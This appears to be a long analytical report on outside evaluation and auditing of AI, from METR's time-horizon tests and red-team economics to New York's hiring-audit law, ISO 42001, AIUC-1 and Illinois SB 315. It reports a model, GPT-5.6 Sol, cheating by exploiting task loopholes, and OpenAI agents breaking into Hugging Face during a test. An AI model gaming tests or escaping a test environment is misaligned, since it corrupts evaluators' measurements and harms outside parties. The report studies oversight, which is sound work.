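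Some tests also require measuring how people perform. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. To measure a model that can do a week's work, METR needs week-long tasks, and someone has to time people doing them. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would require 2,400 hours of skilled work. At $200 an hour, that is $480,000, twice the cost of building the whole test in the example. The tester has to pay for timing again only when models outgrow the tasks.

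### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Cheating includes exploiting a loophole in a task instead of doing the work. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
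| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours |

None of the three treatments is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look too weak, because it may have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes much of the data on the longest tasks, and R&D World reports that the 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

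METR said it did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It had measured an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, much more precisely, estimating that model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, compared with almost 900 times for Sol's 71-hour estimate. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

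Cheating also brings back labour that automation was supposed to save, because someone has to decide which attempts count. If a person spent half an hour reading each of the 1,000 runs in the example, the reading alone would cost $100,000, more than the expert examination. Testers can read a sample or use another model to read the runs, which is cheaper but introduces errors.

METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. According to their report, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment was significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.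 The Center for Investigative Reporting, which owns Mother Jones, is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Greenblatt's complaint was public and concerned his own work.

### Measuring what an attack costs

A method that works once in a hundred tries can be reported as having a success rate of 1% or 98%, depending on how many tries the tester allows. Irregular proposes also reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded.

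| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

The model succeeded more often at the network challenge, but each success there cost four times as much. Many criminals could afford either sum, even though both success rates look low. A result of zero successes is also easier to interpret if the tester reports how much it spent, because a challenge still unsolved after $10,000 of attempts is probably harder than one abandoned after $2.

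If the attempts are independent, an attacker who spends the expected cost of $224 on the first challenge has a 36% chance of failing, and would have to budget about $670 for a 95% chance of success.

The expected cost can also be a very rough estimate. Irregular doesn't say how many runs it made, but one success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. In that case the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost from about $190 to $38,000. A tester would need many more successes, and so a much larger budget, to give a useful price for a rare event.

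Irregular names other limits of the measure. Attackers may have better or worse tools than the tester. Defenders of a live target may notice the first failed attempt, and then the chance of succeeding quickly matters more than the price. The measure best fits criminals who attack many targets and don't care which one they breach.

A developer could also measure how hard an attack is by how long it takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped write this one. Experts first draw up a set of harmful requests. Red teamers then try to get the protected model to fulfil them, and the developer records how many requests each person succeeded with and how long that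 took.

The developer adds this time to the time an attack would take without safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and can use five answers a day. With an unprotected model, that takes 20 days. If the red team's results imply another 30 days to get past the safeguards, the attacker needs 50 days for the same chance of success. The developer then estimates how many people would keep trying for 50 days and how much harm they would do. An attack success rate does not lead to an estimate of harm this way, because it leaves out how much effort attackers are willing to make.

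Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It works badly for harms that require only a few requests, and the time can fall sharply if somebody publishes a method that gets past the safeguards for any request. In one of their simulations, risk passed the limit three months after such a method was published. They assume the developer would react within one month, but both periods depend on numbers they chose for illustration.

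### Paying a red team to succeed

A measurement in hours is useful only if the red team tried hard, so Clymer and colleagues specify how the developer should pay its members. Contractors should receive a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate. Members of the public in a bounty programme should earn money only for harmful requests that they get the model to fulfil. Nobody on the red team should own shares in the developer or stand to gain much from the model's release, because they would profit from failing. The developer should also drop contractors who do much worse than the others.

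The flat wage keeps contractors working on a difficult model. Under a bounty, people are paid only for success and tend to leave a well-protected model for an easier target, so a month without a successful claim may mean only that few people tried.

But in this scheme the developer still sets the bonus and has to pay it when its own safeguards fail. A small bonus would save the developer money and make the safeguards look stronger. Clymer and colleagues ask for "large sums of money" without naming an amount, so an outsider can't judge the result without knowing what the developer offered.

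### Access, publication and legal risk

Outside evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. For the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what METR published. OpenAI had set the same condition for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR disclosed the condition both times. The Sol post still contained the unflattering finding about cheating, so OpenAI did not block all bad news, but readers can't tell what else METR might have written.

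Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI first planned for investigators to spend two days on site in the Hugging Face investigation. They ended up with six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings. But they said that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this concern had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

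Redaction can deprive readers of much of the evidence behind an independent assessment. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers, so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

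METR had the right to say so, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would help other companies go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That may be true, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement, much as it would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

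Researchers who test a public model without an agreement keep control of what they write but may face legal trouble. At an October 2024 workshop, many speakers called for "safe harbors" to protect people who test AI systems in good faith. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) notes that software security already had such protections and AI did not. Safe harbors would help with public models, but testing an unreleased one would still require the developer's consent.

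Government institutes also depend on developers for access to models. Taxes fund them, so they don't need developers' fees, but they can't insist on access that was promised voluntarily. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all promised in 2023 to share models with the UK institute. Haven wrote in September 2024 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so, but that it was uncertain whether OpenAI had given the institute any model before release. She also doubted that the American institute could compete with private salaries.

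### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI published principles for its assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The two companies and four others also signed a voluntary White House accord that called for independent evaluation without saying how it should work.

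The proposed terms were less generous at first. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

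Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture was already a business partner of Anthropic, which had announced a joint business group in December 2025 and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use its Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). Yet Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Faculty's fee may be small for a company of Accenture's size, but the partnership gives Accenture another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. An open letter signed by more than 200 researchers said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the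 developer.

According to the same October update, a METR team had started to receive employee-like access at Anthropic. 春夏冬 (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that the team has six members, can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and does not need Anthropic's consent to publish its risk analysis. The team's work is separate from the heavily redacted assessment described above, so it is too early to say whether readers will see more of the evidence this time.

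OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Its access covers only agreed models, periods and questions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a larger scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the company's own alignment tests and calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's.

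Conversations with staff are especially restricted. Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

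Employees may also be cautious about talking to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Whoever is right, colleagues who have heard both accounts have a reason to say less to evaluators.

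### Who selects, pays and can dismiss them

An evaluator is fully independent only if neither its income nor its access depends on a favourable result. The table compares four evaluators by this standard.

| Evaluator | Who pays for the work | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic (commercial) | Anthropic | Selection, fee and access |
| METR at Anthropic (nonprofit) | METR, if Anthropic's plan for nonprofits applies | Selection and access |
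| Transluce at OpenAI (nonprofit) | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing | Selection, access, approval of staff and redactions |
| UK AI Security Institute (government) | Taxpayers | Access before release |

Anthropic said it was discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. This would remove the fee as a reason to be lenient, but the evaluators could then take on only as much work as their donors would fund. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models, and OpenAI says the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. It may still make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less to rely on.

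Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own embedded evaluators, whereas plants in the Gujarat experiment had to accept randomly assigned auditors. A developer also has little need to dismiss an evaluator, because the pilots are short (six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo) and the developer can decline to arrange another. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be negotiating future access while it writes about the pilot.

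The agreements contain some protection against this. OpenAI may not demand redactions from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI declined, and will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes to that committee. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though outsiders have no other way to learn about those models.

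These pilots are evidence against the fifth step of displacement. Automated tests were cheap and common by 2026, yet both companies added months of expert work after a public failure. Under the sixth step, they would have been expected to add another standard score instead. The pilots are small and voluntary, though, and covering ten releases a year would require far more people than the teams now inside the two companies.

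## Certificates, purchasing rules and audit laws for AI, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic could choose whether to admit outside evaluators, but New York City had already made outside audits compulsory for AI software that helps employers screen job applicants. Under Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

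The audit is built on one number, the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the software advances 60 of 200 male applicants (30%) and 27 of 100 female applicants (27%). The impact ratio for women is 0.27/0.30, or 0.9. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, but it sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies with this law by publishing the figure, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

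### What the ratio leaves out

Many tools score applicants and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argued that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25. Filippi's team worked for Holistic AI, a London company that later carried out many of the audits.

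Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published under the law up to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in a few it was missing for most applicants. Missing data can change the result. If the employer in the first example also had 20 applicants of unknown sex, all women whom the software rejected, the selection rate for women would fall to 27 out of 120 and the ratio from 0.9 to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation for the published ratios and found that 70% could be below 0.8. They concede that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share was 28%.

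The law also lets auditors use invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. About half of any large group will then score above the median, so the ratio will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit with little or no data about its own hiring.

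Even the simple formula caused confusion. No ratio should exceed 1, because each group is compared with the most selected one, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Companies still advertised the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked data on the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

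### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody could tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer without an audit might not use such a tool or might have decided that its tool wasn't covered. The study calls this "null compliance".

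Employers have a financial reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. A published audit could help people suing for discrimination, and such a lawsuit can cost far more than the maximum fine for one continuing violation, which is $547,500 a year. Employers with low ratios have the most to lose from publishing, which may be why 96% of the 386 ratios in the first reports were above 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53% of their audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure, though it sounds much worse. If each audit lists 20 ratios and each ratio has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 56% of audits will contain at least one low ratio. An employer could report whichever way of counting looks better.

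The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and judged it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% of which never reached the department.

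The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but refused to study why it received so few complaints or to commit to fully investigating the potential violations. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells the audits that the law requires and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

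Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law led some employers to avoid the tools altogether. This may have helped applicants, or it may have left them with human screeners whose biases no law requires anyone to measure.

### A certificate for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. In the first stage of certification, the auditor reads documents such as the company's policies and its methods for assessing risks and impacts, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The second stage is the full assessment. A company can pass by running a good process for deciding which risks to accept, but the certificate doesn't show how its models behave, so two certified companies could sell chatbots that resist, for example,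 98% and 40% of the same attacks.

The standard has more outside supervision than most AI certificates. National accreditation bodies approve the certifiers. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for instance, advertises that bodies in the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have approved the British certifier. A separate standard for certifiers has rules on impartiality, conflicts of interest and technical competence, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). But companies still choose and pay their certifiers, as they do with the Common Criteria laboratories.

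Companies advertise certificates for AI agents alongside other credentials. When Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, announced a new certificate for its AI agents, it mentioned ISO 42001 and a SOC 2 report in the same press release. A buyer may not realise that the new certificate concerns the agents' behaviour, ISO 42001 the management of AI, and the SOC 2 report the company's general controls.

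### AIUC-1 and the insurance argument

Fieldguide's new certificate was AIUC-1, a scheme for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. It has more than 50 controls for risks such as data leaks, prompt injection and harmful output. Unlike ISO 42001, it includes attacks on the product itself.

*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the scheme's first approved auditor, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's safeguards, helps close them and then tests the agent against attacks. An audit firm reviews the evidence and writes a report, and AIUC issues the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Quarterly testing suits software that changes often and is a clear advantage over a yearly review of documents.

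The scheme's independence is weaker. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that vendors choose both their auditor and which agent to certify, and that the scheme doesn't define "AI agent". AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies that are paid by the companies they rate. He still considers the report useful evidence that somebody tested the agent's controls, as long as the buyer checks which version and tools the tests covered.

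AIUC's founders argue that a company selling insurance on the agents it certifies will lose money if it certifies bad ones. In Fortune (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist compares the idea to car crash tests, which are run by independent bodies rather than manufacturers such as Toyota. Burglary insurers test alarms for the same financial reason, but they pay the claims themselves. AIUC instead earns commission on a partner insurer's business, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing.

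Whether insurance makes a certifier strict depends on how much of each claim the certifier pays. Suppose a certifier earns $50,000 in fees and commission from a careless vendor that has a 5% chance of causing a $2 million claim, which makes the expected claim $100,000. The certifier would expect to lose $50,000 on this vendor if it paid all claims, but to gain $40,000 if it paid a tenth of them. With these invented numbers, insurance makes the certifier strict only if it pays more than half of each claim. A partner insurer that keeps losing money could still insist on stricter tests, but only after the claims have arrived.

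### Illinois requires audits of large developers

AIUC-1 is voluntary, and until 2026, laws on the most capable AI models relied mainly on developers' own disclosures. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) includes the California and New York laws and parts of the EU's AI Act in this group. These laws generally require developers to assess their own risks and explain how they manage them.

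Illinois went further in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which passed the state House 110 to 0. Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says this gives developers some time to prepare.

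Each large developer must also write and publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. According to the official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results, and exempts some information from the state's freedom-of-information law. Auditing a developer against its own framework has the same weakness as a SOC 2 report, because a developer that promises little can more easily keep its promises. Publishing the framework at least lets outsiders see how demanding it is.

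Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. For the smallest developer covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may deter developers more than the fine.

AI developers hire their own auditors, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this creates a conflict of interest. It makes the same objection to proposals for state-licensed private verifiers that would compete to certify developers. Competition of this kind made New York's vehicle inspectors more lenient. To address parts of the problem, two California bills from 2025 proposed state-approved private certifiers (SB 813) and a public register of AI auditors (AB 1405). The institute would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk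 their own money when they judge a developer's safety.

The table compares these schemes with AVERI's proposal for graded audits, described below it.

| Scheme | What is assessed | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What is published | What happens to a careless assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Impact ratios of a hiring tool | Employer | Employer | Summary of results | The law's duties and fines apply to employers |
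| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | Company | Company | Certificate | Can lose accreditation |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent | Vendor chooses the auditor, but AIUC runs the tests | Vendor | Certificate | Can lose AIUC's approval |
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance | Developer | Developer | Audit results, with some information exempt | Official summary mentions no licensing of auditors |
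| California, New York and parts of the EU AI Act | Developer's own risk management | Generally no outside assessor | Developer | Developer's own reports | Does not apply |
| AVERI's proposal | A developer's safety and security as a whole | Developer, under terms meant to prevent shopping around | Left open | Summary or redacted report | Could lose accreditation |

The table omits the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which leaves most of these questions open.

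### AVERI's four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits of AI developers by how much confidence they justify. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, which promotes such audits. At the first of the four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. At AAL-2 they see more private information, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the whole company. At AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered.

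The paper recommends AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible.

Like the Common Criteria's assurance levels, AALs describe the examination rather than its result. Suppose an AAL-1 audit of company A finds no problems, while an AAL-2 audit of company B finds three serious ones. Company B can truthfully advertise the higher level, and company A the cleaner result. A buyer needs both facts, but a tender that requires only "AAL-2 or higher" would favour company B. Government buyers may well write such tenders, since the paper recommends that they make audits a purchasing requirement.

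Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become "a checkbox exercise". Their safeguards include a standard report that gives the level together with the scope, conclusions and reasoning. Findings would expire automatically when their assumptions no longer held. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for a body that would supervise auditors and could revoke their accreditation, similar to the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. The power to revoke is not enough by itself, since no Common Criteria laboratory was known to have lost its licence by 2012.

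The proposal calls for an urgent search for alternatives to payment by the developer, but doesn't settle who should pay. Its more than forty authors include staff of AIUC, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all get more work if audits spread. They also know the practical difficulties better than most. If the levels inform buyers, developers will probably start paying for AAL-2 and above, and buyers will probably ask about the findings. If nearly every developer settles for AAL-1, as many vendors settled for C2 under the Orange Book, the level will have become a label that gives buyers little information.

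### Is a weak minimum better than none?

Critics of early standards fear that a weak measure becomes fixed because companies build their procedures around it. Audits under Local Law 144 partly support this concern, since nearly all of those that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the groups the law required, although discrimination by age or disability is also a long-standing concern. But *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes auditors who added checks of governance and risk to the required ratio, so the minimum did not stop everyone from doing more. Nobody has counted how many hiring tools received a deeper audit before the law, so it is hard to show that the ratio displaced deeper audits.

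The opposite argument is that, without a common minimum, most systems would receive no outside check. Suppose 20 of 100 hiring tools are biased. A thorough audit detects 80% of the biased tools it covers, and a cheap ratio detects 30%. If only five employers pay for a thorough audit, and one of their tools is biased, those audits detect 0.8 biased tools on average. Checking all 100 tools with the cheap ratio detects six on average, so in this example it detects far more biased tools even if it replaces every thorough audit.

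But if employers can decide whether they are covered and only five get the cheap audit, it detects 0.3 biased tools on average, fewer than the voluntary thorough audits detect. New York's experience looks more like this case, with reports from 18 of 391 employers. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, describes state bills that would cover tools even when human managers play the main role in hiring decisions.

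Illinois leaves developers less room for this kind of choice because its audit requirement depends on revenue, which outsiders can check more easily than the weight a manager gives to a score. But a developer with $400 million in revenue needs no audit, even if its model is as dangerous as a larger competitor's.
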